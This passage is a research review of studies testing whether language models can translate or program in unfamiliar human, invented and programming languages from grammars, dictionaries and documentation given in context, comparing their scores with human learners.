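Tanzer and colleagues also had one person learn Kalamang from the same materials. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that, when translating into Kalamang, this person, whom it describes as a linguist, scored 57.0 chrF and the model, which had a limited context window, scored 45.8.

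In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take up to a million tokens, enough for the entire book. In a post quoted in *The One and a Half Gemini*, Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind, said the model scored 58.3 when translating into Kalamang. He said its translations were almost random without the materials. Shaw and colleagues cite a slightly higher score, 59.1.

Accounts of how the model compared with the learner vary. The company's announcement, *Our next-generation model*, by Pichai and Hassabis, puts the two at "a similar level". Dean wrote that the model slightly exceeded the human baseline, and Shaw and colleagues call its score better than human. The claim that Gemini beat the learner rests on character overlap in one direction of translation. Dean also gave ratings by a human judge, who rated the learner higher. Computer Weekly's *Google claims AI advances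 with Gemini LLM* reports these ratings as 4.36 out of 6 for the model and 5.52 for the learner, and describes the task as translation into English.

The lead of one or two points is also too small to mean much. When Shaw and colleagues ran the test on GPT-4.1 and resampled the sentences, the score's standard deviation was about three points.

*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) raises most of the other objections to the human baseline. Each translation direction had only 50 test sentences, and they were short and easy. The learner could have picked up some Kalamang from the test itself, which would inflate the human score. In Google's study, the learner, who was not fluent, rated both their own translations and the model's. This could have biased the ratings in the learner's favour, and it makes the scores of 4.36 and 5.52 hard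 to trust. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026), which tests models on formal grammars instead, adds that native speakers' judgements are so hard to get for little-known languages that researchers have to rely on string overlap and non-native baselines.

With the book, Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from near-random output to roughly the level of one beginner with a book, at least when writing short Kalamang sentences. A fluent speaker would presumably do much better than either.

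### Examples or explanations

Aycock and colleagues investigated which part of the book had helped the model translate. They separated the example sentences and word pairs, which made up less than a fifth of the text, from the remaining text, about 81,000 words of explanation. They then gave different parts of the material to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model in the same family as the one Google had tested, and scored its translations of 100 sentences.

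| Material in the context | Into Kalamang (chrF++) | Into English (chrF++) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples from the book only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations from the book only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Summary of grammatical features, with no Kalamang words | 10.8 | 13.9 |

The book's examples alone worked as well as the whole book for translating into English. The whole book scored 3.6 points higher for translating into Kalamang, but most of that gap closed when the researchers put the examples and their glosses in a clean list, which scored 33.7. By that comparison, the book's explanations added 0.7 points.

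The highest score for translating into Kalamang using only the book's contents was 38.9, from prompts averaging about 800 words. For each word in the sentence, the researchers included the five examples from the book that overlapped with it most. Prompts containing the whole book, at nearly 100,000 words, scored 34.4. Part of the model's difficulty with the full grammar was evidently finding the right lines, which a simple search program could do for it.

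The researchers then looked for a single factor that could explain all these scores. For each type of prompt, they measured the share of distinct words in the test sentences that appeared in the prompt, and fitted a straight line relating that share to the chrF++ score. The line fitted well in both translation directions, and every type of prompt fell within its 95% confidence band. The total length of the prompt did not predict the score. They concluded that prompts help translation by supplying vocabulary, and that the explanations add no significant advantage beyond the words they contain.

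This is good evidence that vocabulary matters most, but weaker evidence that grammar doesn't matter at all. The analysis has only one data point for each type of prompt, so it could easily miss a small effect. Prompts with more examples also contain more of the vocabulary, which makes the effects of examples and vocabulary hard to separate. A score based on shared characters and words will also tend to reflect vocabulary, regardless of what the model has understood.

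However, other results also suggest that parallel sentences help more than grammatical explanations. When translating into Kalamang, GPT-4.1 scored 44.7 chrF in tests by Shaw and colleagues when given the grammar, 56.7 with parallel sentences, and 58.2 with both. They also describe a study by Hus and Anastasopoulos (2024), who gave GPT-4 Turbo grammar books for sixteen languages. In all but three cases, the model did better with only the dictionary and parallel sentences than with the full book added.

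A grammar book has unusually many worked examples, while manuals for many technical procedures have few or none. If, outside translation too, models learn mainly from examples, they would learn much less from such manuals than their Kalamang scores suggest.

### What the explanations contributed

The explanations alone still more than doubled the model's score, from 11.0 to 22.6 into Kalamang and from 12.7 to 27.5 into English. At first sight, the model seems to have learned from rules.

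The grammar book's explanations probably help translation mostly by supplying vocabulary. Aycock and colleagues used formatting to separate the explanations from the example sentences, so a Kalamang word defined in the middle of a paragraph stayed in the explanations. The explanations were several times longer than the examples and would have held many such words. The regression fits this, since the words in the explanations were enough to predict the translation score with the explanations in context.

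For the prompt in the last row of the table, the researchers took facts about Kalamang from Grambank, a database that records features such as word order and noun cases for many languages, and wrote them out in English. This gave the model a fair amount of grammar but no Kalamang words. Compared with having no reference material, the model did no better translating into Kalamang and about a point better translating into English.

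This isn't quite a fair test of grammar, because rules for arranging words are useless to a reader who doesn't know the words. A better test adds the same summary to the examples, which raised the score by 0.6 points for translation into Kalamang and 0.5 for translation into English. Those gains are tiny, but a score that barely changes when a word is missing its ending might also rise only slightly when a translation really improves.

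The model also did more than look words up. A program that replaced each word with its closest dictionary match scored 18.9 into Kalamang and 18.2 into English. Gemini, given only the word list, scored about ten points higher in each direction. Some of that gain surely came from what it already knew about how sentences work. Given "dog", "fish" and "eat", any speaker of English will guess that the dog ate the fish, without knowing which word has the ending. A sentence in which the fish ate the dog would test grammar better, but a set of short, easy sentences probably has few like it.

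In Pan and colleagues' terms, the model learned the meanings of the words from the context, but recognised the skill of building a plausible sentence from them, which it already had. Aycock and colleagues removed parts of the book but did not alter its rules. Altering them, for example by moving the object after the verb in both the prose and the examples, would show whether the model also learned Kalamang grammar.

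### Languages the model partly knows

Aycock and colleagues repeated the experiment with Nepali and Paraguayan Guarani, which have far more speakers and some presence in training data. They tested each language on a standard set of 1,012 sentences.

The grammar book made little difference for Nepali. Without it, Gemini scored 42.5 into Nepali and 65.2 into English, and every version of the book left the scores within a point of those. The Nepali grammar was also much shorter than the Kalamang one. For Guarani, the whole book lowered the score into the language from 26.6 to 22.2, and the explanations alone lowered it to 19.3. The examples alone lowered it by less than a point.

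A relevant, accurate document can make a model score lower on a task than it would without the document, if it can already partly do the task. One possible reason is that tens of thousands of words about glottal stops and verb classes distract the model from a simple request. An evaluator who tests a model only with the manual in its context could underestimate the model's ability.

The researchers also fine-tuned a translation system, which is the conventional way to add a language. They trained a 1.3-billion-weight version of Meta's NLLB for about an hour on the book's parallel sentences. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but 28.6 into English, against Gemini's 34.4, perhaps because a large language model writes much better English. NLLB never saw the book's explanations, so a model can score 34 into Kalamang without understanding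 them. Later work, such as *SIEVE* (2026), has used the Kalamang materials to train a language model's weights.

### Questions about grammar itself

Translation may be a poor test of grammatical knowledge, so Aycock and colleagues gave Gemini two tasks that depend more on grammar.

In the first, the model saw two versions of a Kalamang sentence, one with its words out of order, and had to pick the genuine one. Guessing gives 50%, and in English Gemini was almost always right. In Kalamang, no prompt helped much when only two neighbouring words were swapped. When all the words were shuffled, accuracy was up to 18 percentage points higher with the examples than with the explanations. The best prompt overall combined the examples with the Grambank summary and scored up to three points higher than the examples alone.

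The second task was glossing, which means labelling each piece of a sentence the way linguists do. The model labelled 45.4% of the pieces correctly with the examples, 40.1% with the whole book and 21.0% with the explanations alone. It again scored highest with the examples plus the summary, at 46.1%, which was better than several systems trained for glossing.

Aycock and colleagues take this to mean that models can use grammatical information if it comes in a suitable form and the task calls for it. The evidence is weak. The glossing test had 447 words, the summary's advantage over the examples was less than one percentage point, and a simple program based on frequencies scored 44.0%. It is clearer that the prose did badly. Visser wrote the book to describe Kalamang for linguists, and a one-line statement that the object precedes the verb is probably easier to apply than pages of such description.

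### Manchu in disguise

A model tested on a real language may know more of it than its closed-book score shows, which weakens any such test. *MiniMax-01* (2025), a developer's report on its own model, suggests that rival models had probably trained on Kalamang data. The developer has an interest in thinking so, but the suspicion is reasonable because the grammar is freely available and the test is well known.

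In their study of Manchu, Pei and colleagues checked whether a model was relying on Manchu it had already read. They replaced every vowel in the Manchu text with the next vowel in the alphabet and every consonant with the next consonant, so that *amban* became *encep*. They did the same to the Manchu in the dictionary and example sentences and left the English unchanged. The disguised language has the same structure as Manchu and an equally good dictionary, but a model can't have read any of it before.

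All the models they tested, from small versions of Llama 3 to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, tended to do slightly worse on the disguised text. They had therefore known some Manchu. The drop was largest for DeepSeek-V3, probably because it trained on large amounts of Chinese text with some Manchu mixed in. For most of the models, though, the gap was small, and most of the skill came from the prompt. (The disguise may even exaggerate the gap, since odd-looking words can break into less convenient tokens.)

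This is the best evidence in the translation studies that models learn something from reference material and don't merely remember it. But it covers only a dictionary and ten similar sentences, from which the models learned the disguised language. Pei and colleagues left the grammar out of the disguised prompts because its text mixes Manchu and English too closely to encrypt one without the other.

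In the ordinary version of the test, the researchers added one kind of help at a time and measured GPT-4o's translations of 337 sentences into English. Dictionary entries for the words raised the chrF score from 21.7 to 31.8, and explanations of the suffixes raised it to 32.9. Ten randomly chosen examples made almost no difference, while ten examples similar to the sentence being translated raised the score to 33.7. Adding grammar excerpts matched to each sentence's features then left it between 33.1 and 33.8. Asking the model to analyse the sentence step by step before translating made the translations slightly worse, because the model carried mistakes from its analysis into the translation.

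Pei and colleagues' conclusion that grammars hardly help is too strong, because they added the grammar excerpts to the prompt after the dictionary. Manchu expresses much of its grammar through suffixes, which the dictionary had explained, so the prompt already contained a good deal of the grammar. The suffix explanations had added only about a point, but that was more than the ten similar sentences added.

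### A linguist with the same book

If a model gets little from a grammar book, the problem may be the book. Shaw and colleagues tested this with Kanuri, a language with nearly ten million speakers in and around northeastern Nigeria but little text online. The main grammar, from 1981, existed only on paper until they scanned and corrected it, so no model could have trained on their digital version.

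GPT-4.1 received a Kanuri dictionary along with either the full grammar, which came to more than 300,000 tokens, or only the grammar's 2,001 example sentences. A linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri received the dictionary and the full grammar. To translate each of 102 English sentences, the linguist broke it into its grammatical parts, looked up the words, used the table of contents to find the relevant sections of the grammar, and revised the draft translation to fit them.

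Native speakers then compared each translation with one by another native speaker and chose the more natural one. To judge meaning separately, native speakers translated the results back into English, and an English speaker chose the version closer to the original. On both scales, a score of 100 would mean the judges had no preference for the native speaker's version.

| Translator and materials | chrF | Fluency | Accuracy |
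|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, dictionary and full grammar | 17.7 | 8.7 | 21.2 |
| GPT-4.1, dictionary and example sentences | 19.2 | 15.4 | 28.9 |
| Linguist, dictionary and full grammar | 19.3 | 11.5 | 26.9 |

The linguist did about as well as GPT-4.1. They had the full grammar and followed a deliberate method, but native speakers rarely preferred their sentences. Writing good Kanuri from a reference grammar is hard even for a trained linguist, so GPT-4.1's low scores can't be explained only by a failure to read the book properly.

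Shaw and colleagues go further and suggest that adding a grammar's explanations to a set of parallel sentences may make translation worse, but their data don't establish this. Most of the differences between the rows are about one standard deviation, and the human comparison uses a single linguist.

The study also shows how much scores depend on the test sentences. GPT-4.1 scored up to 30 points higher on Kalamang than on Kanuri, where the test included sentences such as one about wearing gloves and safety glasses before using a long grass cutter. With the same grammar, the model scored about ten points higher on simple sentences from a Kanuri phrasebook. A Kalamang score of 58 reflects performance on short, easy sentences, not general competence in a new language.

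Shaw and colleagues had expected the grammar to help most with sentences unlike those in the book, so they built a second test from health and humanitarian terms. The model scored 23.4 chrF with the grammar and 24.3 with the examples, and the accuracy ratings were identical, so there was no sign that the grammar helped the model translate unfamiliar material in Kanuri.

### Applying a rule to a particular sentence

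To use a grammar rule, a reader has to find it, notice that it applies to the sentence, work out which words it applies to, and combine the result with other rules. A model might fail at any of these steps. In *Reasoning over Grammar*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026) did most of these steps for the model and left it only to combine the results.

One study used Xibe, a relative of Manchu with about 30,000 speakers in northwest China, and Chintang, which about 5,000 people speak in Nepal. For both languages, linguists have published collections of sentences with every word's grammatical role marked. In the baseline condition, the model got a dictionary entry for each word and a list of the grammar rules needed for the sentence. In the other condition, it got the same rules inside a worked analysis of the sentence. The analysis started from the smallest phrases, named the relation between each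 pair of words, and left a blank for the meaning at each step. The model had to fill in the blanks before translating the sentence.

The analysis helped all but the smallest model. With Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion weights, chrF on Chintang rose from 31.6 to 36.5. Another model graded the translations for meaning out of 100, and their average score rose from 43 to 65. The gains on Xibe were smaller: chrF rose from 35.9 to 37.4, and the average meaning score from 60 to 63.

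The two prompts contain the same grammar rules, but the analysis also specifies which word depends on which, and an expert supplied that information. The prompts therefore differ in more than arrangement, although Pei and colleagues present them as holding the same linguistic information. The experiment shows that a model can use grammar once someone has parsed the sentence for it, whereas a person translating a new sentence with a grammar book has to parse it without that help.

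The researchers then tried to train models to write the analyses themselves. The models soon learned the right format, but they often misread the structure of sentences and chose the wrong senses of words. On Chintang, the 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3 scored 20.8 at baseline and 31.2 with the expert analysis. After training to write its own analysis, it scored 25.1. A further round of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, raised the score only to 25.5.

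In another attempt to make grammar easier to apply, Chen Zhang and colleagues (2025) had experts rewrite a language's rules as computer code, which improved both the translations and the model's success at finding the right rule. Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) describe this work in *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* and point out that it depends on manual work by specialists. In all these cases, the model does better when a person has first turned the description into something closer to a procedure. This suggests that a technical manual with explicit steps and conditions should be easier for a model to follow than a treatise on the same subject, even if the treatise contains more information.

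### Newer models and other grammars

Ravikumar and colleagues also ran a new version of the Kalamang test, with 500 sentences to translate into English. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 11.3 chrF++ with no materials, 25.3 with rules extracted from the grammar and 27.8 with full sections of it. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones because the sentences are different. They took the test sentences from the grammar book itself, so the book probably helps more with them than it would with ordinary Kalamang.

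When the researchers tried the same approach on two other languages, the benefit almost disappeared. With sections of the grammar in its context, the model's score rose from 22.3 to 23.5 on Tuatschin, a Romansh dialect of Switzerland, and from 10.5 to 11.2 on Mandan, a critically endangered language of North Dakota. They suggest that a grammar helps most when the model doesn't already know any of the language. That could explain the small gain on Tuatschin, which resembles other kinds of Romansh that the model has probably read, but not the small gain on Mandan, which they say is absent from training data.

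Vocabulary is a more likely explanation. The Mandan grammar has no glossary, and the researchers could assemble only 459 dictionary entries from another source, against 2,558 for Kalamang. Mandan also uses one long word where English uses several, so a reader will often meet forms that no word list contains. If so, results from Kalamang may overstate what a model can get from a typical grammar.

The same study offers some evidence against contamination. Without any materials, GPT-5.2, a much more recent model than those in the original experiments, scored 12.0 on Kalamang, barely above GPT-4.1 at 11.3. A leading model still could not translate the language from memory, at least in this direction, years after the grammar and the test came out.

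Ravikumar and colleagues did not give GPT-5.2 the book, so their study doesn't show how much a model of that generation would gain from it. The finding that explanations add almost nothing comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a low-cost 2024 model that answered without working through the problem first. Models have since become far better at the long chains of reasoning that applying a rule requires, and developers can train them specifically for this task. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) does this with prompts that contain dictionary entries, parallel sentences and grammar excerpts, and tests the results on languages unrelated to any in the training. Researchers could check at little cost whether the 2024 result still holds by repeating the split between examples and explanations on a current frontier model, with the Kalamang words disguised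 the way Pei and colleagues disguised Manchu.

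## Invented languages and formal rules

When Pei and colleagues disguised the letters of Manchu, they hid its words from the models but left its grammar unchanged. Other researchers have invented whole languages. If they keep a language offline, no model can have read anything in it, so models can't answer questions about it from memory.

Inventing a language also makes scoring easier. A sentence in a real language has many good translations, so the Kalamang studies had to measure overlap with a reference translation. Researchers who invent a language can write the rules so that each sentence has one correct translation, which lets a computer check answers exactly. They can also change a single feature, such as the position of the verb, and keep the rest of the language the same. The drawback is that invented rules are much tidier than those in a real grammar book or manual.

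### Common sense in Camlang

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room*, tested models on Camlang, a new language developed by four linguistics students at Cambridge and Oxford. Each of its features, such as vowel harmony like that of Turkish and changing consonants like those of Welsh, exists in some real language, but the students knew of no language that combines them all. They translated sentences into Camlang in three rounds and revised the rules wherever their translations exposed a gap. They produced a grammar book of 453 sentences and a dictionary of 1,511 entries.

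Camlang words are hard to look up. *Lichéwcymyśür*, for example, which means "when you are answering", has seven parts. The sounds change when the parts join, so none of them appears in its basic form. A reader has to undo those changes to find the parts in the dictionary.

For the test, the researchers translated 47 questions from CommonsenseQA, an English test of everyday reasoning. One question asks what a child who wants to survive needs to do. The six options are study, fall down, play, ask questions, eat, and "none of these". Random guessing would get about 17% of the questions right.

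Only one person took the test, a first-year linguistics undergraduate at Oxford who could consult the grammar book and dictionary. The student spent about 11 minutes on each question, nearly nine hours in total, and got 41 right (87%). GPT-5 had both documents in its context, took under two minutes per question and got 22 right (47%). OpenAI's older o3 model also got 47%, and DeepSeek-R1 got 40%.

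In English, the student scored 91% and GPT-5 scored 96%. The paper's abstract gives GPT-5's score as 98%, but its results table lists that score for o3. The models therefore had the common sense they needed but had trouble reading Camlang. With 47 questions, GPT-5's Camlang score has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, much smaller than its 40-point gap to the student. But one linguistics student can't represent people in general, and a reader without that training might do far worse.

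Some models could search the documents with tools instead of having them in context, and this lowered their scores. GPT-5 fell to 43% and o3 to 28%. One likely reason is that Camlang words change form. In the question about the child, "wants" appears as *ńer*, but the dictionary lists *jer*, so a search for the word as written finds nothing. GPT-4o's searches failed this way for almost every word of that question. It identified one unknown word that recurred in the options and guessed "eat", which was correct.

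Annotators checked the written explanation behind each correct answer to see how often the answer came from correct reasoning. The table shows how many explanations had no mistakes on each point, even if they left something out.

| | Right answers | Sentence structure | Meaning of question | Meaning of options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 | 15 | 16 | 20 |
| o3 | 22 | 9 | 16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
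| Student | 41 | 38 | 36 | 37 |

GPT-5 did best on the options, which are mostly single words, and worst on sentence structure. All three models often reached the right answer after misreading the grammar, apparently by guessing from the individual words. The annotators didn't examine wrong answers, so the study can't show whether word forms, vocabulary or reasoning caused the most errors.

Liu and colleagues also report a strict score, which counts an answer only if its explanation is correct and complete on every point. The student got 55% and GPT-5 got zero. This comparison is too harsh on GPT-5, because in 20 of its 22 right answers the explanation of the options was correct but incomplete. Much of the reasoning in models of this kind is also hidden, so an incomplete explanation doesn't prove that the reasoning was incomplete.

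### Translating with paired rules

Even Camlang's grammar book is written in English prose, which a model has to interpret. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Jackson Petty, Jaulie Goe and Tal Linzen gave models formal rules instead of prose.

A context-free grammar builds sentences by replacing symbols with other symbols or with words. A synchronous grammar does this for two languages at once, because each rule has one half for each language. The paper illustrates the idea with five rules for a fragment of English and Japanese, where S is a sentence, NP a noun phrase, VP a verb phrase and VB a verb:

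1. S → ⟨NP VP, NP VP⟩
2. VP → ⟨VB NP, NP VB⟩
3. NP → ⟨I, watashi wa⟩
4. NP → ⟨the box, hako wo⟩
5. VB → ⟨open, akemasu⟩

Applying the rules one at a time produces a sentence and its translation together:

| Rule applied | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Start | S | S |
| 1 | NP VP | NP VP |
| 2 | NP VB NP | NP NP VB |
| 3, to the subject | I VB NP | watashi wa NP VB |
| 5 | I open NP | watashi wa NP akemasu |
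| 4, to the object | I open the box | watashi wa hako wo akemasu |

Rule 2 moves the verb to the end, and rules 3 to 5 supply the words. In the test, a model gets only the rules and the finished sentence "I open the box". It has to infer which rules could have produced the sentence, then apply the other half of each rule.

In the real tests, both languages consist of made-up words. In one prompt, the model has to translate *sirlob rofxew livhuj*, a subject, a verb and an object. The grammar in the prompt reverses that order in the second language, so the answer is *vacfaq tuvrol zatpuj*. The model gets no example translations.

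The experiments used grammars of 25 to 10,000 rules. In the main experiment on grammar size, GPT-5 translated nearly every sentence perfectly when the grammar was small, and about half when it had 8,037 rules. The smaller GPT-5 mini did equally well on small grammars but began to fail at a much smaller size than GPT-5 did.

| Rules in the grammar | GPT-5, exactly right | GPT-5 mini, exactly right | GPT-5, chrF++ |
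|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 97% | 98% | 99.8 |
| 117 | 98% | 95% | 99.8 |
| 837 | 91% | 58% | 99.2 |
| 4,037 | 75% | 8% | 97.0 |
| 6,037 | 69% | 3% | 95.2 |
| 8,037 | 49% | 1% | 90.9 |

The last column supports the suspicion that chrF++ scores obscure translation mistakes in the Kalamang studies. GPT-5 still scored 91 when half its translations contained an error. With 57 rules, GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in the series, chose all the right words for 80% of the sentences but put them in the right order for only 5%, yet it still scored 86.

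The number of rules overstates how much grammar the models had to handle. In a 57-rule grammar that the researchers print in full, 26 rules describe sentence structure and 31 supply words. The larger grammars seem to have the same core with a longer word list, since every size in the table is 37 more than a round number. If so, the experiment tests the effect of a growing vocabulary, not of thousands of structural rules.

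GPT-5's most common mistakes fit this interpretation. It often used a real word from the target language that was the wrong translation, copied a word without translating it, or left a word out.

GPT-5 also did worse on longer sentences. Averaged over all grammar sizes, it correctly translated 95% of sentences with five or six words, 86% of those with about ten, and 73% of those with about 37.

Word order made almost no difference. The first language always put the subject first and the object last, as English does. The second used one of three orders, including one with the object first and the subject last, which is the basic order of fewer than 1% of the world's languages. With the smallest grammars, GPT-5 was right at least 96% of the time for each order. With grammars of about 8,000 rules, it was right 25%, 21% and 21% of the time.

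Those last scores are well below the 49% in the table, although one of the three orders was the same as in the size experiment. In another experiment, GPT-5 scored 73% with a grammar of 10,000 rules. The results therefore don't establish a number of rules beyond which a model fails, because something else about the grammars or the sentences strongly affects the scores.

GPT-5 translated much less accurately when either language had agreement, where the verb changes to match its subject, as in "I walk" and "she walks". With 25 rules, it got almost everything right when neither language had agreement, but only 40 to 45% right when one or both did. With 10,000 rules, the largest size, accuracy in those cases fell to 25 to 36%, and the hardest case was translating from a language without agreement into one with it.

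Part of this effect may come from the test itself. When only the first language marked agreement, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini tied exactly at 25, 50, 100 and 1,000 rules. Four ties between a stronger and a weaker model would be odd unless something about the sentences or the marking limited both.

Petty and colleagues also varied the script of the second language. With 46 rules, GPT-5 was right at least 98% of the time in Latin, Cyrillic and unpointed Hebrew letters. With about 8,000 rules, it scored 21% in Latin and 15 to 16% in the other two. It sometimes used letters from a different script, in one case putting a letter from an Indian alphabet into a Cyrillic word. In Hebrew with vowel points, no model translated a single sentence correctly at any grammar size. The zeros might again be partly an artefact, since computers can store the same letter and points in more than one order, and an exact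 comparison could reject a translation that looks perfect.

### Do the two findings conflict?

The researchers present their results as a reply to Aycock and colleagues, who had found that a grammar book's explanations gave models almost no help beyond its vocabulary. The researchers argue that models can translate from rules alone, but less reliably as the grammar grows and sentences get longer.

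The first half of that claim is well supported. GPT-5 followed a rule to put the object first and the subject last in a language it had never seen, with no examples to imitate. This meets both conditions set out at the start for acquiring a skill.

But the two studies are hard to compare. Unlike the model in the Kalamang study, GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers, and the paired rules don't require the interpretation that a linguist's prose does. The Kalamang study found that one model gained little from one kind of explanation, which is compatible with a better model following clearer rules.

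The studies' findings are consistent even on the importance of vocabulary, since GPT-5's main difficulty with large formal grammars was finding the right word in a long list. Testing the same model on one of the paired grammars, both in its original form and rewritten as ordinary prose, would show how much performance depends on the format.

Petty and colleagues describe their scores as an upper limit on one part of the task. Their languages have little ambiguity, and each word has a fixed counterpart. Camlang is closer to a real language, but its designers repaired the gaps in its grammar before anyone took the test. Neither study shows what a model does when a document contradicts itself or omits a step.

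### Vocabulary for Klingon and Interlingua

*ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) collects sentences and dictionaries for 21 invented languages. It distinguishes languages whose words come from natural languages, such as Esperanto and Interlingua, from those whose words were made up from scratch, such as Klingon and Kotava. An English speaker can guess that *libere e equal* means "free and equal" in Interlingua, but not what a Kotava sentence beginning *Kot ayik sokoblir nuyaf* means.

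For each word in a sentence, the researchers gave models the dictionary entry with the most similar spelling. For Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, this raised chrF++ by an average of 9.8 points on languages with made-up words and 5.1 on the others. For OLMo-2-13B, the gains were 8.2 and 6.2.

A dictionary should help more when a model can't guess the words. The models also had more room to improve on those languages. Without the dictionary entries, open models averaged 14.5 when translating them into English, compared with 35.2 for the other languages. The experiment supplied no grammar, and texts in most of these languages are online, so it gives weaker evidence of learning from scratch than Camlang does. It does confirm that vocabulary matters across many languages.

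### Programming languages, where mistakes show

A programming language also has exact rules, and a learner can test each attempt by running it. The computer reports an error or produces an output that the learner can compare with the correct one.

Some of the rarest programming languages began as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight single-character commands, and Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models the documentation for five such languages and asked them to solve 80 programming problems in each. The best models solved all 80 in Python, but with only the documentation, no model solved more than five in any one of these languages.

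Adding three worked examples raised the average by less than one percentage point. Letting the models run their programs and try again, up to five times, helped some of them more. With this help, GPT-5.4 solved nine problems instead of two in Befunge-98, a language in which the program runs in several directions across a grid. That was the highest score in the study (11%). Every problem that any model solved came from the easiest quarter.

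GPT-5.4 failed in different ways in different languages. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, between 70 and 100% of its programs never started because they broke the rules of the language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of its mistakes were in programs that ran but did the wrong thing. In these two languages, the model could write a valid program but could not express its method in the few commands available.

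Sharma and Chopra attribute the difference to training data, since Brainfuck has far more public code than the other languages. But by their own count, Befunge-98 has less public code than Whitespace, and the models did much better in Befunge-98, so the design of the language must matter too. These languages are deliberately awkward, and people also work slowly in them, so a low score could reflect unfamiliarity, difficulty or both. The researchers also limited each response to 32,000 tokens, which may be too few for a model that has to work out a long program step by step.

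Rare languages that resemble common ones seem easier to learn. Sharma and Chopra cite a 2025 study by Michael Wang and colleagues, in which material in the context raised accuracy in Pyth, a terse relative of Python, from 17% to 31%.

A new language meant for ordinary use gives a better idea of what documentation can do. Huawei released Cangjie in June 2024, and little public code exists in it. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, gave models 155 small programming tasks in Cangjie and varied their access to the official documentation. These are the results for Qwen3-Max:

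| Help available | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| One search of the documentation | 46% |
| Up to five searches | 53% |
| Browsing and searching freely | 54% |
| Browsing and searching freely, and running code | 74% |

Reading accounts for most of the improvement, and running code adds another 20 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 3% to 63% with the full set of tools, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 45% to 82%. Claude's high score without help suggests that it had already seen some Cangjie in training. On translating programs from Java, the tools raised Qwen3-Max from zero to 72% and DeepSeek-V3.2 from zero to 64%.

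These gains are far larger than any from a grammar book's explanations, but the models started with more relevant knowledge. The 155 problems come from HumanEval, a well-known Python test, so the models probably knew how to solve them and only had to write the solutions in Cangjie. The agent could also try its program on sample tests before finishing, so some of the last 20 points came from ordinary debugging. Of Qwen3-Max's final programs, 81% compiled and 74% were correct. Programs that compiled usually worked, so most of the remaining failures were failures to learn Cangjie itself.

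Programmers consult documentation for software libraries (collections of ready-made code) at least as often as documentation for the language itself. In the Cangjie study, the agent had a tool that returned the documentation for a named data type, including the operations that type supports. When the researchers removed the tool, Qwen3-Max's score fell from 74% to 57%. Finding the right page quickly helped almost as much as being able to run the code.

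A short extract from the documentation helps much less, at least when the model can't test what it writes. In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, Chargeishvili (2026) studied FORM, a language that particle physicists use to handle enormous formulas. FORM can confuse anyone used to other languages because, for example, it has no built-in command for differentiation. Without documentation, none of the general-purpose models in the study wrote a program that ran for any of the 100 tasks.

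Chargeishvili then gave large open models the first 6,000 characters of a guide to FORM's syntax and let them try each task once. On the 89 tasks with a definite answer, the best model got 5.6% right. A model with only 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on 4,633 examples, got 18.0% right without the guide. This comparison doesn't show how the large models would do with the whole manual and FORM's error messages, because 6,000 characters is only two or three pages and the models couldn't run their programs.

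Chargeishvili made the training examples with DeepSeek-V4 Flash, which failed every task in a separate tutorial test when it had no documentation. The model wrote about 10,000 candidate programs, and a script ran each one and passed back any error messages so the program could be repaired. After further checks, 2,465 programs were good enough to train on. This suggests that a model that can't write in a language on the first try may still produce a good deal of working code in it if something reliably rejects its mistakes.

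This limits how far the results from programming apply to other procedures. A compiler finds an error in seconds, gives the line number and can be rerun as often as needed. Someone changing over a bottling line may discover a mistake only when the caps leak, and the leak won't show which step caused it.

### Olympiad problems and newer models

Most of the models in these studies are out of date. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models have done much better at a related task, solving problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad. Contestants get a few sentences in an unfamiliar language with translations, and must work out the rules and translate more. In the blog post *Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?*, yongzx reported that GPT-5 Pro answered only 8 of 98 questions from the 2025 contest correctly without internet access. With access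 it did very well, partly because it could find the official solutions.

In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues tested models on the problems from the 2026 contest before their release, so no model could have seen them in training. The olympiad's jury marked the answers by the same rules it used for the students, without knowing which model had written them. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 points, which would have placed it fourth among 255 contestants. Gold required 70. Gemini 3.6 Flash reached silver level. Two entries from an open competition for models small enough to run on one modest chip would have finished in the bottom 5%.

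The olympiad is harder than Camlang in one respect, because contestants have to discover the rules before they can apply them. GPT-5's 47% is therefore probably well below what the best current models could score in Camlang. But each olympiad problem fits on a page or two, so a gold medal doesn't show that a model can keep track of thousands of rules and words.

The jury also noticed that students tended to build one compact analysis that explained a whole problem, while the models reasoned question by question and sometimes contradicted themselves about the same rule. This weakness could matter more in a long document. Sánchez and colleagues had asked for a separate explanation with each question, which may have encouraged that approach, but even the strongest models missed broad patterns that students found.

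## Hundreds of worked examples in context, compared with training

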